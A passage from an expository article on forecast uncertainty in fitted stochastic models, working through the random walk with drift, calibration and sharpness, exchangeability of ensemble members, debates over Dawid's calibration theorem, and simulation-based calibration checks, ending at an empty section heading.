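# Forecast uncertainty from fitted stochastic models: why it is trusted and where that trust fails

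## What does a fitted stochastic model say about the future?

A stochastic model is a set of equations in which some of the terms are random. Most also contain parameters, unknown numbers that are estimated from data. After this fitting, the model can generate artificial histories and futures. The probabilities it gives to future values form its predictive distribution. Forecasters often work with an ensemble, a collection of simulated futures drawn from that distribution. Each simulated future is a member, and the scatter of the members is the spread. Weather services build ensembles by running a numerical model from slightly different starting states, and the Bank of England issues its inflation forecasts as predictive distributions (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, 2007).

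People commonly read the spread of a forecast as the range of what may happen. Whether they should depends on which kinds of uncertainty the spread includes. A one-line model with two parameters is enough to show these kinds.

### The random walk with drift

In a random walk with drift, each new value equals the previous value plus an average change plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + εₜ

Here μ is the drift, and the shocks εₜ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Each shock changes every later value by the same amount, so the series wanders away from any fixed line. Economists use the equation for series that grow over time, such as national income. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied it to the logarithm of the cost of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer.

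The fitted drift is the average of the n observed steps. The intermediate values cancel when the steps are added, so this average is the last value minus the first, divided by n. The estimate of σ² is the sum of the steps' squared deviations from their average, divided by n − 1. Suppose a series climbs from 0 to 50 in 100 steps, and the steps have a standard deviation of 2. The fitted drift is then 0.5 and the fitted σ is 2.

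To simulate one future, a computer starts from the last value, 50, and at each step adds 0.5 and a fresh random shock. Ten steps make one path, which is one member of the ensemble. After 10,000 repetitions, the forecaster sorts the end values and discards the lowest 500 and the highest 500. The remaining range is a 90% prediction interval. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) described this method and distinguished a prediction interval, which is for a future value, from a confidence interval, which is for a fixed but unknown parameter. Chatfield also pointed out that each interval holds for only one horizon (how far ahead the forecast reaches). The chance that a path strays outside its intervals at least once in ten steps is well above 10%, and the forecaster can estimate it by counting the paths in the ensemble that do.

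So far the recipe treats the estimated drift of 0.5 as the true drift, which it almost certainly is not. The estimate is the average of a hundred noisy steps, so it has a standard error of σ/√n, here 0.2. Forecasters can include this uncertainty in the ensemble in more than one way. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a chapter of a course book on time series, recommends simulating new versions of the past data and refitting the model to each. The workshop page *Probabilistic Forecast* uses a shorter method, drawing new coefficients for each simulated path from normal distributions whose standard deviations equal the coefficients' standard errors. In the random walk, each ensemble member then gets its own drift, perhaps 0.4 or 0.7, and keeps it for the whole forecast.

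### Adding up the variance

The random walk is simple enough to check the ensemble by hand. Write m for the fitted drift. The forecast h steps ahead is the last value plus h·m, and the error of that forecast is

h·(μ − m) + (the sum of the h future shocks).

The future shocks are independent of one another, so their variances add up to h·σ². The error in the drift has variance σ²/n, and because the forecast repeats this error at every step, it enters multiplied by h, which multiplies its variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

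forecast variance = h·σ² + h²·σ²/n

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derived the sum this way, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the same expression for the costs of technologies. Ninety per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean. With σ = 2 and n = 100, this gives the following figures.

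| Horizon h | Shocks | Parameter uncertainty | Total variance | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 4.04 | ±3.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 44 | ±10.9 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 300 | ±28.5 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 800 | ±46.5 |
| 200 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | ±80.6 |

Ten steps ahead, the forecast is 55 and the interval runs from about 44 to 66. Parameter uncertainty hardly matters at this horizon. An interval that ignored it would be 55 ± 10.4 and would still contain the outcome about 88% of the time. At a hundred steps, as many as the forecaster has observed, shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the forecast variance, and an interval based on shocks alone would contain the outcome only about 76% of the time. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the drift contributes more than the shocks do. Sampson (1991) showed in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances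 and Confidence Intervals* that parameter uncertainty makes the forecast variance grow with the square of the horizon, rather than in proportion to it as it would with shocks alone.

Ordinary software does not always include the second term. *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, compares two functions from the same forecasting package. Both fit the same random walk to 50 simulated observations and forecast 40 steps ahead, but only one of them allows for uncertainty in the drift. By the sum above, its interval should be about a third wider at the 40th step.

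The sum needs a correction because σ is itself an estimate. Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails when there is little data. With 100 steps of data, this widens the interval at horizon 10 from ±10.9 to ±11.0. With five steps, the number they used for most of their tests, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.13. The sum also assumes independent shocks, and positive correlation between neighbouring shocks would widen the spread.

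Farmer and Lafond estimated from 33 yearly changes that the price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year, with yearly noise of about 15%. After allowing for correlated shocks, they put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. An investor can use this probability, which a trend line alone does not provide. Over those 17 years, parameter uncertainty adds about half as much variance to the forecast as the shocks do.

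### The missing entry

Both terms of the sum measure how far off the forecast may be if the series really is a random walk with drift, and neither accounts for the possibility that it is not. Forecast uncertainty therefore has three sources: shocks, parameters and structure (the form of the equations). The usual calculation covers shocks and sometimes parameters, but not structure.

Practitioners list the sources of forecast uncertainty slightly differently. Hyndsight splits structure into the choice of model for the past and whether the process will continue unchanged into the future. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy (1999)*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, makes a similar split and adds errors in measuring the economy's starting state. A forecaster can treat an uncertain starting state like an uncertain parameter, by giving it a distribution and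 starting the ensemble members from different values. Structure is harder to treat this way because it would require a distribution over equations, including those nobody has thought of.

Under the common definition, given in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks (2024)*, a model is well specified if some value of its parameters makes its distribution match the process that produced the data, and misspecified if no value does. More data reduce parameter uncertainty. If the series above had 10,000 observed steps instead of 100, the parameter term at horizon 10 would fall from 4 to 0.04. But more data generally do not correct misspecification, as the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification (2026)* points out; the estimates converge to the best-fitting version of a wrong equation.

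Forecast uncertainty depends on the form of the equation. Clements and Hendry compared the random walk with a straight line plus independent noise. The two can look alike on a chart and are hard to tell apart statistically in short series. But in the straight-line model a shock lasts only one period, so with known parameters the forecast variance is the same at every horizon instead of growing as it does for the random walk.

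Suppose a random walk generated the series of 100 steps, but the forecaster fitted a line to it. The residuals around the best line would typically have a variance of about n·σ²/15, or 27. The standard formula for a line would then give a 90% interval of about ±9 at horizon 10 and ±10 at horizon 100. The random walk gives ±46.5 at horizon 100, but the forecaster could not tell from the calculation for the line that its interval was too narrow.

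In simulations with 100 observations, Clements and Hendry found the same failure in the estimated growth rate when they fitted lines to random walks that grew by 2.5% a period. The average reported standard error of the growth rate was 0.043 percentage points, but the estimates actually scattered by 0.515, twelve times as much. When they instead fitted random walks to data from a line, the reported standard error was about ten times too large. Structural error can therefore make a forecast look too certain or too uncertain, and we can't tell which from the reported uncertainty alone.

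An example from the oil market suggests that uncertainty about a model's structure can be the largest part of forecast uncertainty. Chatfield describes how the statistician David Draper assessed ten econometric models proposed for predicting the price of oil from data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the overall predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given the selected model, which is normally the only part that analysts count. Even so, he could measure structural uncertainty only by the disagreement among ten existing models.

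### Calibration and sharpness

The variance sum may omit a source of uncertainty, so its output needs to be checked against events. The standard for this check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Philip Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* uses rain forecasts as an example. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other stated probability. Weather scientists also call this property reliability, as in Dirkson and Buehner's 2025 paper *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*

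The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage. At horizon 100, the ±10 interval from the straight line fitted to a random walk would contain the outcome in only about one case in four.

That interval is still much narrower than one that reflects the full uncertainty. The narrowness of a predictive distribution is called its sharpness, and it depends only on the forecast. Anyone can make a forecast sharper by stating narrower intervals, so sharpness is valuable only when the forecast is also calibrated.

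A forecast can be calibrated and still be unhelpful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky. Over the years this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Gneiting and colleagues quantified the problem with a simulated weather record of 10,000 days. For each day, they drew a state of the atmosphere from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw the state and quoted the correct distribution for the day. A second forecaster ignored the state and always quoted the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. This kind of forecast is called climatology.

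The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of the outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%, so coverage alone gives no basis for choosing between them. But the ideal intervals were 3.29 units wide on average and the climatological ones 4.65, about 40% wider, because the climatological forecaster ignored the information in the day's weather.

Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, apply the same rule to uncertainty estimates in general. Calibration has to come first, because a forecaster who put sharpness first would prefer the straight line's ±10 to the random walk's ±46.5. If the data came from a random walk, the outcome would fall outside the ±10 range about three times in four.

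## Why would the spread of its forecasts be a guide to what happens?

A computer produces the members of an ensemble, and the world produces the outcome. The spread of the members is a guide to the outcome only if both follow the same distribution. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The model is well specified, so the process that generated the data belongs to the model class.
2. The forecaster's distribution for the parameters reflects what the data leave unknown about them, no more and no less.
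3. The computation is right, so the simulated futures really are draws from the predictive distribution.
4. The same process continues as far as the horizon.

### From the premises to the forecast

The random walk with drift shows where each premise enters. Take σ as known. By premise 1, the observed steps came from this equation with some true drift μ, so the error in the fitted drift m has variance σ²/n. By premise 2, the members' drifts scatter around m with that same variance. By premise 3, the computer adds h independent shocks of variance σ² to each member. By premise 4, the world adds h shocks of the same kind to the real series and keeps the drift at μ. Measured from the central forecast, the two results are

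outcome: h·(μ − m) + (the sum of h future shocks)

member: h·(its own draw of the drift error) + (the sum of h simulated shocks)

The two are independent of each other and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance. Someone given nine members and the outcome as ten unlabelled numbers could only guess which one was the outcome. Statisticians call such quantities exchangeable because their joint distribution stays the same when we reorder them. Bröcker and Kantz (2011) write in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting* that in a reliable forecast the outcome "behaves like just another ensemble member".

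For more complicated models, the argument usually relies on Bayes's theorem. The forecaster starts with a prior distribution for the parameters and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Each ensemble member then uses its own set of parameters, drawn from the posterior. If the true parameters came from the prior, then, given the data, they have the same distribution as the draws, and the real future has the same distribution as the simulated ones.

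When a premise fails, the outcome can differ systematically from the ensemble members. The straight line fitted to a random walk violates premise 1, and an ensemble that ignores uncertainty about the drift violates premise 2. A programmer violates premise 3 by entering the variance, 4, where the software expects the standard deviation, 2. The simulated shocks are then twice as large as they should be, so the outcome lands near the middle of the ensemble too often. Statisticians look for such errors with synthetic data, for example by simulation-based calibration.

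Premise 4 is different because past data cannot reveal its failure. Suppose the drift of 0.5 drops to zero just after the last observation. The 90% interval for 100 steps ahead is still centred about 50 units above the last value, and it would contain the outcome only about 45% of the time. A longer record from before the change would not have warned the forecaster. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, follows David Hume and Karl Popper in accepting that no argument can justify such a step from past to future without being circular.

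### Where the outcome falls among the members

Exchangeability leads directly to a probability. Suppose there are n members and no ties. Together with the outcome they make n + 1 values, which can fall in (n + 1)! different orders from lowest to highest. All these orders are equally likely, because relabelling exchangeable values does not change their probabilities. The outcome occupies any given place, say third from the bottom, in n! of the orders, since the members can fill the remaining places in n! ways. The probability of that place is therefore

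n! / (n + 1)! = 1 / (n + 1)

With two members A and B and an outcome O, the six orders are ABO, AOB, BAO, BOA, OAB and OBA. The outcome is lowest in two of them, highest in two and between the members in the other two.

Nine members, ranked by value, leave ten places where the outcome can fall, each with a 10% chance. The outcome therefore has a 10% chance of falling below all the members, a 10% chance of falling above them, and an 80% chance of falling between the lowest and highest. That last chance rises to 90% with 19 members and 98% with 99. In an ensemble of 10,000 runs, the 90% interval runs from the 501st member to the 9,500th. It spans 8,999 of the 10,001 places, so it covers the outcome 89.98% of the time.

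The derivation does not use the shape of the predictive distribution, so the result also holds for skewed and heavy-tailed forecasts. It still depends on the premises. If nine members of the random-walk ensemble are simulated without accounting for uncertainty about the drift, the outcome at horizon 100 has twice their variance and falls within their range only about 67% of the time.

The 80% is also an average over many ensembles. Nine members sometimes fall close together by chance, and are then less likely to bracket the outcome. This happens less often with a larger ensemble.

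Bröcker and Kantz showed that the rank result requires only exchangeability. This is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, which is how forecasters often describe ensemble members. If a weather service pools its forecasts for all winter days, the members are correlated, because on a cold day nearly all of them are cold. But they are still exchangeable with the outcome, so each rank still has probability 1/(n + 1).

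The weaker condition also helps with forecasts of whole maps, which have no natural order. Hansen and Smith had proposed leaving out each map in turn and measuring the shortest network that connects the rest, which gives one number for each map. These numbers depend heavily on one another, because any two of the networks share nearly all their maps. Bröcker and Kantz proved that the numbers are still exchangeable, so the forecaster can rank them.

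Exchangeability requires that only chance distinguishes the members, so it does not describe an ensemble that combines clearly different models, one of which might always run warm. Weather scientists use histograms of past ranks as a test, but a flat histogram is necessary for reliability, not sufficient, so it does not establish exchangeability.

### A forecaster who learns from each outcome

A weather forecaster issues a forecast every day and learns the outcome before issuing the next. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* contains a theorem about this situation that seems to need none of the four premises. Dawid assumed only that the forecaster is coherent, meaning that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can combine bets the forecaster considers fair into a certain loss for the forecaster. A coherent forecaster has a joint distribution over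 everything that might happen, and each forecast is a conditional probability from that distribution, given everything learned so far.

To check the forecaster, we choose a set of test days. The choice of a day may depend on anything known the day before, including the forecast, but not on that day's outcome. We might take all days with a forecast near 30%, or every day that follows a rainy one. Among the first k days, let rₖ be the share of test days on which it rained, and fₖ the average forecast for those days. By the theorem, the forecaster's own distribution gives probability one to the statement that

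rₖ − fₖ → 0

whenever the test days go on for ever. The same holds for intervals: a coherent forecaster is certain that 75% of an endless series of 75% intervals will contain the temperature.

The proof treats forecast errors as winnings in a fair game. Count a rainy day as 1 and a dry day as 0, and subtract the forecast. Given everything known the day before, the forecaster expects this error to be zero on average, and its variance is at most 1/4. Dawid divided the error on the first test day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3 and so on, and added up the results. The variance of this sum can never exceed

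¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41.

The winnings in a fair game with bounded variance converge, by the martingale convergence theorem. A standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

Dawid considered the theorem a problem for the theory of coherence, because no evidence can reduce the forecaster's certainty. Suppose the temperature has exceeded the forecaster's median on 80 of the last 100 days. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each of those days was like the toss of a fair coin, so a record that lopsided had a probability of less than one in a billion. Yet the forecaster already used the record to calculate tomorrow's median, so must still give the temperature a 50% chance of exceeding it, and would be incoherent to correct the median upwards.

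Real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, and no sensible forecaster is certain of being so. Dawid wanted to assign probability zero only to events we can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exactly specified point, and poor calibration is not one of them. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a computer program for medical diagnosis, and should change them when they conflict with reality. He conceded that this policy is incoherent and does not guarantee better forecasts.

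The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. He argued that nobody could write down a complete joint distribution, because it would have to include a response to every possible record, anticipating all future data and even new meteorological theories. This suggests a milder reading of Dawid's policy, in which forecasters who revise their probabilities are correcting an approximation to that complete distribution. Kadane also pointed out that coherence is a weak requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

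### When the certainty is justified

That person will lose their certainty within a week, but Dawid also described a case in which the forecaster is right to be certain. Suppose the data come from an objective distribution P, and the forecaster uses a model with a few parameters and a prior that rules out none of their values. Suppose also that the forecaster would eventually learn the true values from the data if the model were right. If the model includes P, the posterior narrows onto the true values and the forecasts approach the true probabilities. Under mild conditions, the forecasts are then well calibrated in fact as well as in the forecaster's opinion.

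Premise 1 returns as the condition that P belongs to the class, and premise 4 is implicit in the assumption that a single P governs the whole sequence. Premise 2 becomes weaker, because enough data will correct a poor prior as long as the prior has not excluded the truth. But this is a long-run result, so a forecaster with five data points still depends on the prior.

Dawid concluded that if a model's calibration appears to fail, the whole model is discredited. Passing a calibration test is weaker evidence that the model is right, because a wrong model can pass some of these tests.

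### The objection that the certainty is internal

Outside the special case, a forecaster's certainty of being calibrated reflects only the forecaster's own beliefs. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, called long-run calibration "otiose" for this reason. Two coherent forecasters may disagree about every day's weather while each is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run, so their certainty gives us no reason to prefer either of them. Seidenfeld also warned against rewarding short-run calibration, because doing so encourages forecasters to ignore relevant evidence and quote the more predictable frequency of some larger group of cases.

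Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no coherent distribution can take its own record into account and be calibrated whatever happens. Dawid had thought such a distribution doubtful but not impossible. The one-page proof constructs, for each forecaster, a different kind of weather in which the true chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, when the forecast is 70%, the chance of rain is 30%. Over many such days, it rains about 30% of the time, so the forecaster remains miscalibrated.

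Real weather does not respond to forecasts, but it could still produce a sequence of outcomes on which a forecasting system is miscalibrated. Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system has uncountably many such sequences, and concluded that failure of calibration is as normal as success. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, replied that the sequences on which every computable forecasting system fails are still sparse in one sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero.

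Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, answered with a different measure of size. Consider all infinite sequences of snowy and snowless days. A set of these sequences is nowhere dense if we can extend any finite beginning to a longer one that no sequence in the set starts with. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Topologists regard meagre sets as negligible and call a property typical if only a meagre set of sequences lacks it.

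Belot proved that the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set, even under a very weak definition of calibration. The definition splits the days into those when the forecast chance of snow is at least 50% and those when it is lower, and requires only that the average error go to zero in each group. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding any finite number of days to a sequence. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting sequence, and the second wants to prevent it. By a known theorem, the set is meagre exactly when the second player can always win. On each turn, the second player writes snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and no snow otherwise, so each added day has an error of at least 0.5 in size. The second player continues until the average error in one of the two groups is at least 0.25 in size. This happens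 infinitely often, whatever the first player does, so the average errors cannot both go to zero.

Each computable forecasting system succeeds only on a meagre set of sequences. There are only countably many such systems, and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so they all fail on a typical sequence. Belot concluded that if rationality requires coherence, it also requires us to be certain of success at a task where success is rare among the possibilities we are considering.

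How much this matters depends on whether topological typicality is any guide to the sequence we will actually see, and there is a reason to doubt that it is. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated only if half the days are snowy in the long run. Tosses of a fair coin produce such sequences with probability one, yet by Belot's theorem the set of these sequences is meagre. Someone who took topological typicality as a guide would therefore expect the frequency of heads for a fair coin not to settle at one half. Dawid's reply is weak for a different reason. It uses a forecaster's own probabilities to measure the set of sequences on which that forecaster fails, when the forecaster's reliability is what is in question. A forecaster therefore needs a reason from outside both arguments to think that the model will succeed on the actual sequence. Premises 1 and 4 would supply that reason.

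Belot reports that Schervish considered calibration in the limit remote from practical questions. Kadane had pointed out that no finite record constrains a limit, so a forecaster who was wrong for a thousand years could still be calibrated in the end. For decisions, calibration matters on the finite set of forecasts that someone acts on. Höltgen's *Practical foundations for probability* (2024) shows that calibration on such a set lets us anticipate how well a policy will turn out. Suppose an organiser hires a tent for each of 50 events with a forecast 30% chance of rain. If the forecasts are calibrated on those 50 days, the tent will be needed about 15 times, and the organiser can compare its cost with the damage it prevents.

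Dawid later conceded most of the objection. In a 2004 article, he wrote that a belief held with probability one guarantees nothing about the physical world, and that the basic assumption of exchangeability cannot be physically tested. He kept calibration as a test, and held that forecasters should drop or modify models that fail it and use the rest tentatively. He had already proved in 1985 that any two computable forecasting systems that are fully calibrated on the same sequence must agree in the long run, so it eventually makes no difference which of them a forecaster uses. But a definitive calibration test typically needs infinitely many observations.

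### Is the truth in the class?

A forecaster must then decide whether to assume premise 1. The usual terms for this choice come from a 1994 book by the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, where M stands for the set of candidate models. In the M-closed view, one of the candidates is the true process, but nobody knows which. In the M-open view, the true process is outside the set and nobody can write it down. In their intermediate case, M-complete, the forecaster can conceive of the true process but cannot include it among the candidates, perhaps because it is too complex. Statisticians do not fully agree on where M-complete ends and M-open begins, according to *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024).

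An advantage of the M-closed view is that probability theory also handles uncertainty about the model. In Bayesian model averaging, the forecaster gives each candidate a probability, updates these probabilities with the data, and uses them to weight the forecasts in a mixture. Suppose the candidates are the random walk and the straight line, and each has a probability of one half after updating. Their 90% intervals at horizon 100 were ±46.5 and ±10. If both forecasts have the same centre, the mixture's 90% interval is about ±36. This interval would contain the outcome 80% of the time if the random walk is true and almost always if the line is true, which averages to 90%. If the data came from a third equation, such as a random walk whose drift changes over time, this calculation no longer gives the coverage.

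Few forecasting problems are strictly M-closed. *Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment and selection* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) gives only one kind of example, a computer simulation in which one of the candidate models generated the observations. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the M-open view as clearly more realistic for economics, although most of the theory assumes the M-closed view. It also reports the main objection to model averaging in an M-open problem, which is that a forecaster who knows every candidate is false has no obvious reason to give each one a probability of being true.

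One response is to change what "true" means. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) treats the data-generating process as the beliefs a person would reach with unlimited time to reflect, and the model as an approximation to those beliefs. This gives the probabilities a meaning even when nobody thinks the model is literally true. But considered beliefs can also be wrong about the weather, so Seidenfeld's objection still applies.

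Another response is to act as if the problem were M-closed and check how well the forecasts do. Vehtari and Ojanen consider this often reasonable because model averaging has predicted well in practice. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) points out that when data are limited, a simplified version of a complex true model may even predict better than the true model. It also warns that treating an M-complete problem as M-closed often produces a biased forecast.

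Forecasters who accept the M-open view usually turn to cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, fit the model to the rest, score its forecasts of the held-out part, and repeat this for other parts. As *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) explains, the past observations stand in for draws from the true process, so forecasters don't have to specify that process. This removes the need for premise 1 but not for premise 4, because the scores describe future forecasts only if the model keeps failing in the same way. The length of the record also limits how far ahead forecasts can be tested. With 100 observed steps, a forecaster can compare the random walk and the straight line on many forecasts ten steps ahead, but on none 200 steps ahead.

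## What does a test on synthetic truth establish?

A synthetic truth is a simulated series that stands in for reality during a test. The forecaster can make the series as long as needed, which allows tests at horizons that no real record reaches. The forecaster also knows the parameters that generated it, which nobody knows for a real series.

In the simplest version of the test, the forecaster's own model generates the data. Most of the premises behind the forecast spread then hold by construction. The model is well specified, and the process stays the same throughout the forecast period. If the true parameters are also drawn from the forecaster's prior, the correct posterior accurately describes the uncertainty about them that remains given the data. Only the computation could then be wrong, so a failed test points to an error there.

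### Simulation-based calibration

For the random walk with a normal prior, a formula gives the posterior. Most models have no such formula, and a program has to produce approximate draws instead. It will return numbers whether or not they are right. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a general check for such programs. To apply it to the drift of the random walk, take σ = 2 as known and give the drift a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The check then has five steps:

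1. Draw a drift from the prior, say 0.7. This is the true drift for the round.
2. Simulate 100 steps of the random walk with that drift.
3. Give the fitting program the simulated series, but not the drift, and let it return 99 posterior draws.
4. Count the draws that lie below 0.7. This count is the rank of the true drift, a number from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat the round with a new drift, perhaps 1,000 times, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

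The theorem behind the check holds for any model and any prior. If the program returns L independent draws from the exact posterior, and there are no ties, then

P(rank = r) = 1 / (L + 1) for r = 0, 1, …, L.

Given the simulated data, the true parameter is a draw from the posterior. It is therefore exchangeable with the program's draws, so the counting argument for ensemble members also applies to it. The theorem also holds for any single number calculated from the parameters, such as the sum of two of them.

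A correct program thus produces a flat histogram, apart from chance variation. With 1,000 rounds and ten bins, each bin should hold about 100 ranks, and 99% of the time a given bin will hold between roughly 75 and 125. Larger departures have characteristic shapes, which weather scientists already knew from ranking outcomes among ensemble members:

- A U shape means that the true parameter falls too often near the ends of the draws. The computed posterior is too narrow.
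- A dome means that the true parameter falls too often in the middle. The computed posterior is too wide.
- A slope means bias. If the draws are too high on average, the true parameter gets low ranks too often and the histogram falls from left to right.

Entering the variance, 4, where the software expects the standard deviation, 2, would produce a dome-shaped histogram. The posterior standard deviation of the drift comes out as 0.37 instead of 0.20, so the true drift lands in the two outermost bins only about 4% of the time instead of the expected 20%.

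Talts and colleagues produced a U shape by a similar mistake when they simulated regression slopes from a prior with standard deviation 10 and fitted the model with a prior whose standard deviation was 1. Tall spikes at the two ends can also arise more harmlessly, because many programs produce each draw by slightly changing the one before. Neighbouring draws then resemble each other and cluster on one side of the true value. Keeping only, say, every tenth or hundredth draw usually removes the spikes.

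The check can also measure how much error a known approximation introduces. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation on a model for mapping HIV in Kenya, using 1,000 simulated surveys. They found that low ranks were slightly too common. They judged the approximation good enough for a country where about 5.4% of people have the virus, but inappropriate for Australia, where the figure is 0.1% and most samples would contain no cases. A program that passes the check for one model and prior may therefore fail it for others. Each new model needs its own check, which takes hundreds or thousands of fits before the forecaster turns to the real data.

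Talts and colleagues state that the check concerns computation and offers no guarantee "that the model will be rich enough to capture the truth at all". For example, a program that fits straight lines correctly will always produce flat histograms, because every simulated series really is a line plus noise. If the real series is a random walk, the program's long-range intervals will still be far too narrow.

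### Passing without using the data

A program can also pass the check while ignoring the data. Suppose it returns 99 draws from the prior every time, whatever the simulated series. The true drift is also a draw from the prior, so it is exchangeable with the other 99, and its rank is uniform. But the forecasts would be almost useless. At horizon 100, the random walk's 90% interval would be about ±168, compared with ±46 if the program used the data correctly. Like the forecaster who always quotes the climate average, this program is calibrated but not sharp. Bürkner and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to study sharpness too.

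*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that this blind spot comes from ranking only the parameters. Statisticians had long believed it was inherent in the method. When the program returns the prior, its errors cancel across rounds. The true drift usually ranks near the top of the prior draws in rounds where the simulated series rises steeply, and near the bottom in rounds where it falls. The histogram of ranks is therefore badly lopsided for each half of the rounds but flat for all of them combined.

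The forecaster can fix this by ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters. Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood, which is the model's probability density for the simulated data at a given parameter value. The forecaster calculates it for the true parameter and for each draw, then ranks the true parameter's likelihood among the others. A correct program still gives uniform ranks. But if the program returns the prior, most of its draws fit the data much worse than the true parameter does. In the random-walk example, the true drift has a higher likelihood than about 91% of prior draws on average, so the ranks cluster near the maximum.

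Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two unknown means and three observations. When the program ignored all the data, the likelihood ranks showed the fault after a handful of simulations, while the ranks of the two means looked fine throughout. When it ignored only the first observation, the check needed about 20 simulations. When it ignored one observation out of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored observation alone showed the fault much sooner, but a programmer would first have to suspect that the program was ignoring it. Such a small omission usually changes the posterior only slightly, so it matters less for the forecast.

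They also proved that for every incorrect posterior, some data-dependent quantity has non-uniform ranks. One such quantity is the ratio of the correct posterior density to the computed one, but calculating it requires the correct posterior, so it is not a practical quantity to check. The theorem also applies only to mismatches between the simulation and the fitting program. Modrák and colleagues repeat the warning that the method cannot reveal a discrepancy between the model and the process behind the real data.

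### Testing near the observed data

A prior often covers parameter values that the real data later rule out. The original check averages over all of them, so it can miss a fault that affects the fit to the real data, or report one that doesn't. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, proposed running the check after the data have arrived. The forecaster fits the model to the observed data, draws a parameter value from the posterior to serve as the truth, and simulates a second data set from it. The program then fits the observed and simulated data together, and the forecaster ranks the chosen value among draws from the new posterior. If the program is correct, the ranks over many repetitions are again uniform, because a posterior can serve as the prior for further data.

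One of their case studies used a model of 50 groups with five observations each. Two of its parameters are the standard deviations between and within groups. The model has two mathematically equivalent versions. The "centred" version draws each group's mean directly, and the "non-centred" version draws a standardised deviation for each group and multiplies it by the standard deviation between groups. After 500 rounds of the original check, both versions looked well calibrated.

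Säilynoja and colleagues then conditioned on particular data sets. In the first, the groups differed widely and the noise within them was small. The centred version passed, but the non-centred one produced too few high values for both the overall mean and the standard deviation between groups. In the second, the groups were nearly identical and the noise was large, and the centred version failed, often overestimating the standard deviation between groups. The original check had missed both faults because each arises only in a small part of the range that the prior covers. The software had issued warnings, but these did not show the direction or size of the bias.

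The original check can also suggest miscalibration that is absent near the observed data. It did so for a model of hare and lynx numbers, where the new check found no miscalibration near the record of pelts that fur traders collected from 1900 to 1920. The prior had allowed many parameter combinations that produce unrealistic populations, and the program performed poorly only on those. The new check was also faster, running 500 rounds in 2.5 hours, while the original took 6.5 hours for 250.

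The real pelt record determines which parameter values the forecaster tests, but the model always generates the second data set. The ranks can therefore be uniform even if real hares and lynxes do not follow the equations.

The same caution applies to newer methods that train a neural network to do the fitting. The network learns from pairs of parameters and simulated data, then fits a new data set almost instantly, so thousands of rounds take only seconds. But the test cases come from the same simulator as the training data. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) warn in *Simulation-Based Inference* that the results can suffer severely if no parameter setting makes the simulator resemble the observed data. A test on more simulated data contains no such case.

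### Twin experiments and the perfect model

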